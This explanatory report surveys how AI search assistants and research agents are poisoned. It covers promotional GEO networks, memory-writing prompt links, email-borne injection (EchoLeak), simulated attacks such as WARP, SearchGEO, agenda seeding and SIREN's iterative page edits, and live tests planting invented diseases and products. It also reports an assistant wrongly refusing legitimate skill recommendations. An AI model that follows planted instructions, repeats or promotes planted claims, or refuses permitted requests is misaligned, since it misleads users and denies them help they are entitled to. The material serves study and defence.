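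In March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service at work, using ranked lists as its example. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of promotional articles with titles offering rankings fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles written as buyers' questions became more common. The number of accounts publishing promotions each month did not fall. The timing suggests that the writers adapted to the broadcast, though clients may have started asking for something else.

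### From citations to answers

To find out whether the network's articles reached assistants, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants for recommendations in the categories where the network's clients sell. The answers to nine such questions cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. Network accounts had written 4.5% of these pages. Including pages whose title or byline matched the network's articles or accounts raises the share to 7.2%, and including every page that named the client raises it to 20%. The last figure is an upper limit because it includes genuine news and reviews.

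Exposure depended heavily on the assistant. Network accounts had written 18% of the pages cited by Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, a platform Baidu also runs. An account on the right platform may therefore be more useful to an attacker than many accounts elsewhere. In ChatGPT's answers, the researchers found pages that named a client but none that they could trace to the network's accounts or titles. But they used models from 2024 through an API, so this is weak evidence about the current product.

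It is much harder to tell whether the articles changed any answers. In a second test covering 14 clients, the answers named the client 52% of the time and a leading brand in the same category 68% of the time. Nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without the articles, so the 52% may not be due to the articles, even though it seems high for lesser-known brands. If volume alone worked, clients with more articles should have appeared more often, but Tang and colleagues found no such relationship among the 14 clients or among 40 others tested separately.

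They also found that answers named the client 59% of the time when at least one cited page did, and 15% of the time otherwise. An already well-known brand would produce the same pattern. In their abstract, they claim to demonstrate "the effectiveness" of the placements, but the evidence supports only what they describe in the results section, which is exposure and shared claims without a proven causal effect.

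The evidence is stronger for the bicycle brand. The network's articles described a traditional hierarchy of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with the client as king. Wenxin repeated this in two of three runs, and Gemini did so from one of the network's articles on Bilibili. A phrase this unusual probably came from the campaign. But a motoring website outside the mapped network had published an article sharing a 2,630-character passage with one of the network's, and the researchers couldn't tell who had copied whom. Google's AI Overviews handled the claim better, naming an established rival as king and attributing the client's title to commercial promotion.

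The clearest example of a changed answer comes from the March 2026 broadcast, which, according to Tang and colleagues, showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. A product that doesn't exist has no genuine reviews or reputation, so the planted articles are the only plausible source of the recommendation. But a successful demonstration does not show how often the service fails, and an invented product may also face no competition from honest pages about the same name.

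### Links that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to get users to add promotional notes to their own assistants' memories.

The method uses web addresses that contain the text of a prompt. Most major assistants accept these, so clicking such a link opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. A company can put the link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The prompt requests the summary the visitor expects, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft reports that these prompts run automatically after the click. Anyone who hovers over the button can see the full address, though few people are likely to read it.

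Suppose the maker of the Marlow 2 puts such a button on its blog. If the assistant follows the instruction, it saves a note that the maker is an authority on water filters. Weeks later, the user asks which jug to buy, and the assistant retrieves the note, which now looks like the user's own preference. Unlike in ordinary indirect prompt injection, the instruction first arrives where the user's question should be rather than in a retrieved page, so a filter that treats only retrieved text as untrusted could miss it.

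Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days. They found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in about 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts asked the assistant to treat a site as a trusted source, but the most aggressive inserted whole paragraphs of marketing copy. The researchers traced the practice to free tools that make it easy to add the buttons to a website.

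These figures count attempts and do not show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft writes that how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. It does show that the note can be saved, using a fictional website that ends up in an assistant's list of memories. Its story of a finance director who chooses a supplier on poisoned advice is hypothetical.

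A saved note may also have little effect. Telling an assistant that a site is trustworthy is less direct than planting a false answer to a particular question, and the effect depends on how the assistant weighs the note against its search results. Most assistants let users inspect and delete saved memories, but users first have to suspect a problem. However, the count covers only links that appeared in email, so it would miss buttons that appeared only on web pages.

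### Company files and mail

Inside a company, the people with write access are mainly employees, who can often add files to a folder that the company's assistant searches. In 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated an attack of this kind, called ConfusedPilot, on Microsoft's Copilot for businesses. They planted a document containing false information and an instruction to prefer it to other documents, and Copilot repeated the falsehood. The researchers had set up the environment for the purpose. Because the attack combined poisoning with an injected instruction, the result does not show what effect the false information would have had alone.

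Outsiders can write to an assistant's sources by emailing its user, if the assistant reads the user's email. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in 2025, started with an email containing instructions for Copilot to leak confidential data. When the recipient later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email and follow the instructions, even if the recipient hadn't clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

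In EchoLeak, an email from a stranger became part of the material that the assistant searched. An email with invented claims about a supplier could get in the same way and might bias the assistant's answers, and it would contain no instruction for a filter to detect. EchoLeak did not show whether the assistant would rely on such an email over the company's own records.

### State propaganda and missing sources

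Governments can publish on the open web like anyone else, and they can afford to do it in bulk. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a case that *The Guardian* reported in August 2026. An Israeli-funded website posing as an American think tank published a hundred reports in nine days. The reports totaled more than half a million words, and none had a named author. *The Guardian* called this an effort to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute, wrote that an advertising firm had created the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

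The attempt was large, but the article gives no example of a chatbot that cited the reports or changed its answer because of them. The number of words is a poor guide to the likely effect, because a hundred reports on a hundred narrow subjects might affect more answers than a hundred reports on one subject.

Researchers have argued longest over the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Some suspect that its operators write for AI systems more than for people, a practice they call LLM grooming. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in 2025 that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation because of gaps in the available information, not because of manipulation.

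A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist. Retrieval makes such subjects risky because a propaganda page may have few other pages to outrank. A chatbot could therefore cite the Pravda network even if its publishers never intended to influence chatbots.

The choice of test questions strongly affects what researchers find. If they ask about an obscure false claim that only the network has published, its sites will be among the best matches. It would be more worrying if its pages displaced reliable ones on subjects the press had covered thoroughly. Researchers can't tell from a citation alone which of these has happened, or what the operators intended.

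Both explanations can be true. A propagandist can invent a story and publish it on dozens of sites, creating a subject that no reliable page covers. That void then explains why the method works, but the operators may still have planned it.

A shortage of good pages doesn't explain every weak citation. When Mochizuki and colleagues asked assistants about two small American parties, the Libertarian Party and the Constitution Party, GPT-5 took more than 90% of its citations from official party websites. Gemini and Claude took around 40% of theirs from sources that anyone could write to. Those sources were not necessarily false, and the three systems may not search the same index. But GPT-5 found the official pages, so the other two relied on weaker sources at least partly because of how they search and select.

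## How do assistants respond to poisoned search results in simulated tests?

In simulations, researchers ask a system the same question with and without the poisoned text, a comparison that citations can't provide. One way to do this is retriever interposition, in which researchers add the test text to real search results before the model reads them.

### Do research agents keep finding the same pages?

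An attacker who wants to poison a deep-research agent through an existing page needs a page that the agent is likely to read. Zhang and colleagues looked for such pages with 176 questions in 11 groups. Each group covered one subject, such as how to cancel Xfinity internet service or which antivirus program is best, in many wordings. They chose subjects on which people value other users' advice and someone could profit from manipulation, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

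Three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, researched the questions using Google results. User-generated content made up between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, each agent retrieved some of the same editable pages for two or more questions. STORM found 48 of these shared pages for the questions about Xfinity and its owner, Comcast, but only one for the questions about weight-loss supplements, where sources such as health authorities may dominate the results.

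The researchers also put the questions to two commercial agents, though they could see only the agents' citations and not their searches. User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's (3 of 748). Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity in its answers to 19 questions.

These counts suggest that Gemini is the easier target, but they come from clean runs, so they don't show how either agent would treat a poisoned page. OpenAI's low figure is also hard to interpret, because its agent may rarely retrieve such pages or may read them without citing them.

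### What thirteen words can do

Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack called WARP using GEOSTORM, software that intercepts search results. For each agent and group of questions, they chose the editable page that had appeared most often in the clean runs. Whenever a search returned that page again, GEOSTORM added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service. If no search returned the page, the agent did not see the promotion. The test therefore measured whether agents encountered the promotion at all, whereas the laboratory attacks on closed databases had mostly made such exposure easy.

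The planted sentence went at the end of the page's snippet, the extract of about 25 words that accompanies a search result. The open agents usually see only the snippet of a Reddit page, because Reddit blocks them from fetching the rest. The planted sentence was therefore about a third of what they read from that page.

In one test, the planted sentence promoted Sol Azteca, a fictitious Mexican restaurant near Austin. Without that sentence, Co-STORM recommended real restaurants, including Matt's El Rancho. When the sentence was added, its report still praised Matt's El Rancho but also described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended", citing the Reddit page.

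| Agent | Exposure | Reports naming the invented product, after exposure | Reports naming it, out of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

In the detailed results, 38% to 51% of reports name the product when the poisoned text has reached the agent, and 22% to 37% do across all runs. The abstract instead describes the 38% to 51% as the share of generated reports that cite the attacker's content.

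Whether an assistant names the product is also a weak test of an attack's success, because a passing mention counts as much as a top recommendation. In one example, OmniThink wrote that frustrated Xfinity customers might turn to services such as CancelEase, which doesn't exist, and then described Xfinity's own cancellation methods. A reader might ignore the suggestion or give account details to a fraudster.

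All three agents used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them come from the software around the model. Co-STORM adds every snippet it retrieves to its notes and cited the poisoned page every time it was exposed to it. OmniThink keeps only the passages closest in meaning to the section it is writing, which filtered out some of the planted text.

Reading whole pages gave only limited protection. In a second test, GEOSTORM added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, which were typically about 1,000 words long. The planted text made up at most 4% of everything the agent retrieved, yet after exposure, 30% to 53% of the reports named the invented product. This test poisoned three pages per group instead of one, so the results are not directly comparable with those of the first test.

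The results also varied by subject. After exposure, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency, which is plausible, but each group contained only 11 to 33 questions, so the rates are rough.

After Reddit moderators reported real attempts to promote supplements, the researchers added a supplement test. They adapted 460 questions from posts about supplements, focusing on compounds with little good evidence. Co-STORM received the planted text for 99 questions and named a nonexistent compound in 46 reports, or 10% of the total. The paper calls these mentions recommendations, but in its published example Co-STORM wrote only that some users had switched to the compound.

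The rate was lower than in the main test because the questions were more varied and the searches returned the poisoned page less often. When a search did return the page, Co-STORM named the compound about as often as it had named the other invented products. Getting the text retrieved seems to be the harder part of this kind of attack.

The rates in the main test are probably higher than they would be for current commercial agents, for two reasons. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might flag an unfamiliar name. It also took its target pages from the agents' own search records, although the paper describes an attacker who finds targets by searching Google. Anyone can collect those records by running an open agent, but an attacker targeting Gemini would have only its citations.

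### Why agreement beats hidden text

WARP used the same model throughout and mostly one kind of planted text. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, varied both. In their test, SearchGEO, they gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and six times with different attacks, making 308 cases per model, 264 of them with an attack.

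SearchGEO assumes that the attacker's pages rank well. The first search for each question always returned them, usually in the top one or top three of ten results. An attack counted as successful if another model judged that the answer recommended the attacker's invented product or service, even if it also warned the user to consult a professional. With clean search results, no answer recommended an invented product.

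Two of the attacks used text that a browser doesn't display but a program may read. One gave the model instructions, and the other presented false evidence for the product. A third attack put the claim in the search snippet but not on the page, and it succeeded 1.2% of the time on average. The remaining three attacks used visible text. One used a single page made to look like an authoritative source. Another used three pages of different kinds, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, that independently praised the product. The last used three pages that cited one another.

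Every attack failed on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the success rates for five of the other models.

| Model | Hidden instructions | Hidden false evidence | One false authority | Three agreeing pages | Three pages citing one another | All six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0% | 2.3% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 9.1% |
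| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% | 31.4% |
| Average of all 13 models | 0.3% | 2.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 13.4% |

The overall rates depend on the mix of attacks tested, and half of those attacks hardly ever worked. An attacker would choose a more effective one, so the columns for agreeing pages are a better guide to the risk once the attacker's pages rank well.

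Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which teaches models to recognise and refuse commands hidden in a page. Pages that merely agree with each other contain no commands, and the model reaches the recommendation itself. The results for Gemini 3 Flash support this explanation, because text hidden in the same places succeeded 18.2% of the time when written as false evidence and 2.3% when written as instructions.

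The agreeing pages also outnumbered the page with hidden text three to one. A further test on Gemini 3 Flash separated the two effects. One visible page from the agreeing set succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating the same authoritative page made little difference, and neither did moving the planted pages lower in the results. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have treated pages that looked different as independent sources, although one attacker had written them all.

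Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, found a similar weakness in ten agents. They kept the false claim and the number of poisoned pages the same, but presented the claim first as a bare assertion, then as part of a guide or review, and then with ratings, certifications and user feedback. The more support the claim appeared to have, the worse the agents were at recognising the false evidence. Agents that could search and open pages for themselves resisted the final recommendation better than systems that received all the pages at once, but they weren't consistently better at spotting the false evidence.

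An attacker can also influence what the agent looks for. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) test an attack called agenda seeding, which introduces a made-up measure for comparing products. For example, an attacker might plant a page claiming that buyers should compare water-filter jugs by their "lead-lock rating", on which the Marlow 2 scores well. An agent that accepts the measure may search for products' ratings and organise its comparison around them.

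In 3,520 simulated research runs, agenda seeding made the attacker's product the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports. With the same budget, ordinary promotional pages and injected instructions had almost no effect. Promotional text succeeded in WARP and SearchGEO, where the measure was whether the product was named or recommended, a less strict test than being the top pick. The best attack may therefore depend partly on how prominent the attacker needs the product to be.

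### Which models resist, and what caution costs

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini resisted nearly every attack in SearchGEO's main test, apparently for different reasons. Sonnet often flagged some results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the rest. GPT-5.4-mini usually searched only once, and Chen and colleagues infer that it relied mainly on what it had learned in training.

More searching did not guarantee better resistance. DeepSeek V4-Pro averaged almost five searches per question, more than twice as many as Sonnet, and still recommended the attacker's product in 9.1% of cases. More reasoning may not help much either. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tested agents that ranked listings after a search tool returned a planted snippet, and found that a higher reasoning setting had little or no effect on the attack's success for most models.

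Sonnet scored 0.0%, but in 8 of its 264 attacked cases the answer moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim without recommending the product. Across all 13 models, this happened in 15% of the failed attacks that used pages citing one another.

A smaller test made the difference between Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini clear. It involved OpenClaw, a real AI assistant that carries out tasks with add-ons called skills. The researchers asked both models to recommend a skill for each of ten high-stakes jobs. With clean search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. Sonnet never gave a useful answer, and in eight cases it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills.

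The researchers then added three agreeing pages about an invented skill. Sonnet again refused all ten requests. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the skill every time and supplied the command to install it, which could have run an attacker's software on a real computer. The researchers also compared the models on six matched jobs for each of three systems that use such skills, including OpenClaw. Of the 18 invented skills, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17, GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Sonnet accepted none.

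These results make sense if GPT-5.4-mini relies on prior knowledge. Its training data probably covered antivirus programs and diabetes supplements well, so an unfamiliar brand has to compete with familiar ones. The data may have covered little about add-ons for a new assistant, in which case the planted pages have no familiar alternatives to compete with.

Sonnet's caution depended partly on the stakes. The researchers rewrote four of the jobs so that the skill only read information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Sonnet then stopped rejecting OpenClaw as illegitimate, but it still failed to give a useful answer in 75% of cases. Sonnet made no false rejections in small clean tests with another assistant, Hermes Agent, and with ordinary developer tools. The false rejections may therefore be specific to OpenClaw, and ten cases are too few to show how often they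 affect users.

A low attack success rate alone doesn't show that a model has good judgement. A model that rejected every unfamiliar product would score 0%, but it would also never recommend legitimate new ones.

The software around a model also affects how often an attack succeeds. When Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw's standard set-up, with a few changes for the experiment, the success rate of the single false authority rose from 27% to 59%. For DeepSeek V4-Flash, the rate fell from 23% to 11% in the same set-up. Chen and colleagues did not identify which part of the software caused these changes. A rate measured on a bare model may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for a product built on it.

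### Moving a real business to first place

A careful model has reason to doubt an invented product because it has no genuine reviews, but a real business that wants a better ranking is harder to dismiss. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested the case of a real business on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*.

The researchers asked each model for ranked lists of restaurants, wildlife tours, hotels and vegan-pizza restaurants in named cities. Anthropic's tools retrieved the live pages, and the researchers saved copies. For each list, they chose a real business that the model had left out or, in one case, placed last. They edited the saved copy of one page that mentioned the business, then sent all the pages back through Anthropic's API as search results.

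This replay kept the other pages and their order the same, so a change in the ranking could be attributed to the edit. The researchers also replayed the unedited pages 160 times to check for chance variation, and the chosen business never came first.

Sonnet 5 was also the editing model, whichever of the two models was being tested. It wrote the edits, saw the resulting rankings and tried again, up to 20 times per trial. Each trial allowed one type of edit, such as adding a ranked list to the page or putting a claim in an image description. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but in only 12 of them on the first attempt. The trials came from eight combinations of question and model, with success rates from 26% to 100%, so the overall rate of 50% is not an estimate of how often such edits would work in general.

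Repeated attempts can also produce successes by chance. To test for this, Caville and colleagues tried each successful edit ten more times in fresh sessions. The business kept first place in 94% of the replays with Haiku but only 58% with Sonnet, so some of the successes with Sonnet depended on chance.

As in SearchGEO, plain claims worked better than instructions. In the four combinations where the researchers tried every type of edit, claims in the visible text, such as a made-up editors' ranking, reached first place in 10 of 12 trials, compared with 2 of 12 for instructions in the visible text. Sonnet sometimes flagged the instructions as an attempt to influence it and named the page they came from.

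In one trial with Sonnet, the editing model added general praise to the link titles and image descriptions on a tour operator's own website, but the operator received only an honourable mention. Sonnet was supporting its top choices with ratings and review counts, so the editing model added false figures of the same kind. The operator rose to second place, and Sonnet attributed the figures to the company's marketing. When the editing model repeated the claim across many links, the operator dropped off the list. On the ninth attempt, a more selective version moved the operator to first place, and Sonnet now presented the false figures as fact.

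Caville and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models because their method needs an interface that shows the text of a retrieved page and then accepts an edited copy as a search result. Anthropic's interface does both, and the researchers found no equivalent from OpenAI or Google. The choice of company therefore doesn't mean that Claude is unusually vulnerable.

Replay also leaves out part of a live search, where the search engine might rank the edited page lower or the assistant might discard or shorten it before the model reads it. But an attacker could use replay to test edits privately before publishing one.

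### Why the success rates differ

The three main tests gave the attacker different amounts of help and counted different things as success.

| Test | Does the poisoned text reach the model? | Attempts | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARP, by Zhang and colleagues | Only if a search returns the page | One | The report names an invented product | 22% to 37% of all reports, depending on the agent |
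| SearchGEO, by Chen and colleagues | Yes, in the first search | One | The answer recommends an invented product | 0% to 31% of attacked cases, depending on the model |
| SIREN, by Caville and colleagues | Yes, in every replay | Up to 20 | A real business comes first | 62 of 124 trials |

Two of the tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, which helps separate the effect of the model from that of the method. The model recommended the attacker's product in 12.5% of SearchGEO's attacked cases, but SIREN got its chosen business to first place in 39 of 62 trials with the same model.

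Much of the gap probably comes from the repeated attempts. In the combinations where SIREN tried every type of edit, the first attempt succeeded in 6 of 46 trials (13%) with Haiku and none of 46 with Sonnet 5. These rates are close to SearchGEO's 12.5% for Haiku and 0.0% for Sonnet 4.6, though the match may be partly coincidental because the tasks were different. Even so, SIREN's later successes don't show that Sonnet 5 is easier to mislead than Sonnet 4.6.

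Luo and colleagues argue that success rates are not comparable unless researchers also report what the attacker knows and can do. Their scale distinguishes between attackers who publish new pages, those who edit a page that agents already retrieve, and those who can insert entries directly into search results. SearchGEO's attacker publishes new pages, but these are guaranteed to appear in the results. Its success rates, like those from closed databases, would be lower on the live web if searches often missed the attacker's pages.

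The open agents and replays also lack whatever ranking and filtering a commercial assistant applies before its model reads a page. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks, defences and related measurements, published up to September 2026, and found none that tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. Their review excluded news reports and company blogs, so it did not count demonstrations by journalists.

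## What have tests on live assistants found, and whom did they expose?

In a live test, researchers put content where a deployed assistant can find it, then ask the assistant about it. Other people's assistants may find it too. The largest live test was published in October 2026, too late to be included in Luo and colleagues' review. Earlier tests either left out part of this process or came from outside security research.

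### Pages that ordinary searches wouldn't find

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, tested commercial assistants in a way that exposed few of their users. They set up 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on a domain they controlled. The pages ranked too low for ordinary searches to return them, so the researchers told Bing Copilot and Perplexity to look on that domain. Someone who asked for a good camera without naming the domain was unlikely to see the invented ones.

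This design measures how a page affects an assistant's recommendations once the assistant has found it. When Bing had to choose between an invented camera and real ones, it recommended the invented camera 34% of the time if the camera's page contained no attack and 59% of the time if the page contained an injected instruction. The second rate was about the same as for cameras from established brands (58%). When several products' pages carried instructions, each product received fewer recommendations than when none did, and Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything.

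In one test the researchers did not name the domain. They added a footnote to their laboratory's already well-ranked GitHub page, claiming that GitHub was the only reliable source on their work. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim, and Bing Copilot and Perplexity often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, even though it was the top search result. Anyone who looked up the laboratory could have received the same answer, but the claim was only about the researchers.

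These rates are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues found that injected instructions were the most effective text for influencing search assistants. Two years later, hidden instructions almost always failed in the simulation by Chen and colleagues.

### An invented disease and an invented champion

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team began spreading it in early 2024 with two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research before peer review. The papers contained obvious jokes, and at least one included an explicit statement that the paper was made up. By April 2024,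 Copilot and Gemini were describing bixonimania as a real condition, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms fitted it.

Some of these replies answered questions that already named the disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that when she only described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. The replies are examples, so they don't show how often the chatbots would have mentioned bixonimania to a real patient.

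She wanted to show students how text from the web ends up in a model's training data. But the replies came within months of the posts, and Copilot searches the web, so retrieval probably explains at least some of them. The test can't distinguish replies that came from retrieval from those that came from training data.

Many people have sore eyes, so this test could have reached users with a real medical question. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that her team had consulted physicians and patients to keep the harm low. But other researchers cited the work in a peer-reviewed article and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which she believes made the chatbots more likely to treat it as real. The preprint server has since removed both papers. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents lists the experiment as *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment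 With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, chose a safer subject in February 2026. He wrote an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. The other names were invented or belonged to reporters who had given permission. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated it, and that Claude did not.

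Probably few people came across the claim by accident. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show almost no searches on the subject. The lack of interest also made the test easy, because no honest page competed with Germain's.

Another journalist's failed attempt suggests how much competition from other pages matters. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article naming herself the winner of a later contest, but the assistant she tried still named Germain. He suspects that his BBC report helped, since it repeated the claim while explaining that it was false, and other blogs had picked it up too. The coverage came after his original result, so it can't explain that result, but it may have made the false claim harder to displace.

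Germain had also posted an article about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When Scientific American's presenter searched for them during the interview, Google's AI Overview described two of the officers as real. The article was therefore still online and could reach other people.

Google later clarified that its spam policy covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, as India TV reported. According to 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, similar tricks still worked afterward.

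### Twenty-seven articles and ten assistants

Germain and Osmanovic Thunström showed that an attack can work, but not how often. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this on ten assistants, four used mainly in English and six mainly in Chinese.

They first asked each assistant 120 questions and recorded which sites it cited. For each assistant, they then picked the most-cited site on which they could publish. They picked the same site for some assistants, so there were nine sites in total, including Medium, YouTube and the Chinese portal Sohu.

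On each site, the researchers posted articles about three topics: an invented technology called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. Every article contained markers, invented names, phrases or figures that had not appeared in the assistants' earlier answers or in web searches. A marker in a later answer was evidence that the assistant had drawn on the article. For a week, they asked every assistant five questions a day about each topic.

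Of the 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker. Most of the citations were in answers to questions about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, which eight of the ten assistants cited within the week. The table counts each assistant's answers about the protocol from the day that assistant first cited an article.

| Assistant | Answers counted | Cited an article | Repeated a marker |
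|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |
| Qwen and DeepSeek | – | Never | – |

These percentages leave out the days before the first citation and the two assistants that never cited an article. Across all ten assistants and the whole week, about 37% of answers on this topic cited an article. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* also notes that the paper does not specify which Google product "Google AI" refers to.

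Perplexity often cited the articles but never repeated a marker. It may have taken their general message without the distinctive details, or listed them as sources and used little from them.

Assistants cited the articles on the other two topics much less often. Only three assistants cited the keyboard articles, in about 9% of all answers, and only three cited the articles on programmers, in about 5%. Markers appeared in four answers about the keyboard and three about programmers, counting from the first citation. The debate about programmers already had plenty of genuine coverage. The keyboard, like the Cactus Gravity Protocol, was fictitious, but questions about what to buy may have brought in pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause.

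Liu and colleagues then tried ten more invented subjects, including a snack shop, a toy and a bookstore, with one post on each of three sites. Nine of the ten appeared in at least one assistant's answers. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the assistants misread its name. Out of 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker. This shows that the first result did not depend on one odd phrase, but all ten subjects were again invented. They do not claim that an attacker could reliably change recommendations or answers on subjects of the attacker's choice.

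### Who could have met the posts

Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety from their posts. They used ordinary accounts, and for these posts they did not impersonate anyone, automate account creation or buy engagement. They deleted the posts within four weeks of the end of each phase, then questioned all ten assistants again to check for remaining traces.

People were protected from the Cactus Gravity Protocol mainly because nobody had a reason to ask about it. The articles on programmers lacked that protection, because people choosing a career do ask whether AI will take junior jobs. Those articles gave an invented statistic attributed to a report that doesn't exist. The paper counts answers to the researchers' own questions, so it doesn't estimate how many other people received the statistic.

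In another test, the researchers chose five real but little-visited travel destinations and posted two articles about each, with conflicting claims, on different sites. Their rules barred safety and medical claims, but the paper's summary of the articles includes polluted water, toxic gas and rust on cable-car parts, which are hard to reconcile with those rules. The researchers used the claims as markers and did not try to establish whether they were true. Travellers and people whose income depends on visitors could have come across the claims before the posts came down.

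The researchers had the least control over material they paid someone else to post. Posing as scientists who wanted more attention for a publication, they paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, using accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. Within another hour, ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had cited one of the posts and repeated its markers.

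The vendor owned those accounts, so the researchers could only ask the vendor and the sites to delete the posts, and they did not assume the requests would work. The technique was harmless, but a harmful falsehood would have been just as hard to withdraw. One purchase also cannot show how often such services succeed.

### What happens between posting and answering

Simulations add the poisoned text directly to the search results or to a saved page. On the live web, a site has to accept the text, a search index has to include it, and the assistant has to rank it highly enough to use.

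Moderation varied greatly between sites. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and publish harmless test posts on 22 platforms, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. On 18 of the 22, posts appeared within minutes or with no visible delay. Reddit was among the hardest, because its communities require users to earn points from other users before posting and often delete new users' posts. It was the most-cited site for both Google AI and Grok, but it wasn't among the nine sites in the main test. In the WARP simulation, Zhang and colleagues added their sentence to search results for Reddit pages, so they didn't have to post on Reddit.

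Indexing took from one day to more than five. Doubao cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol on the first day after publication, while citations by ChatGPT and Wenxin increased between the third and fifth days. A researcher who checked only on the second day might have concluded that ChatGPT was immune.

Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day and kept asking questions for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao kept citing the deleted articles throughout, probably from stored copies. By contrast, Tousseyn reports that citations of Otterly.AI's Reddit communities vanished once Reddit removed the communities. Someone running a live test therefore can't assume that deleting a post ends other people's exposure to it.

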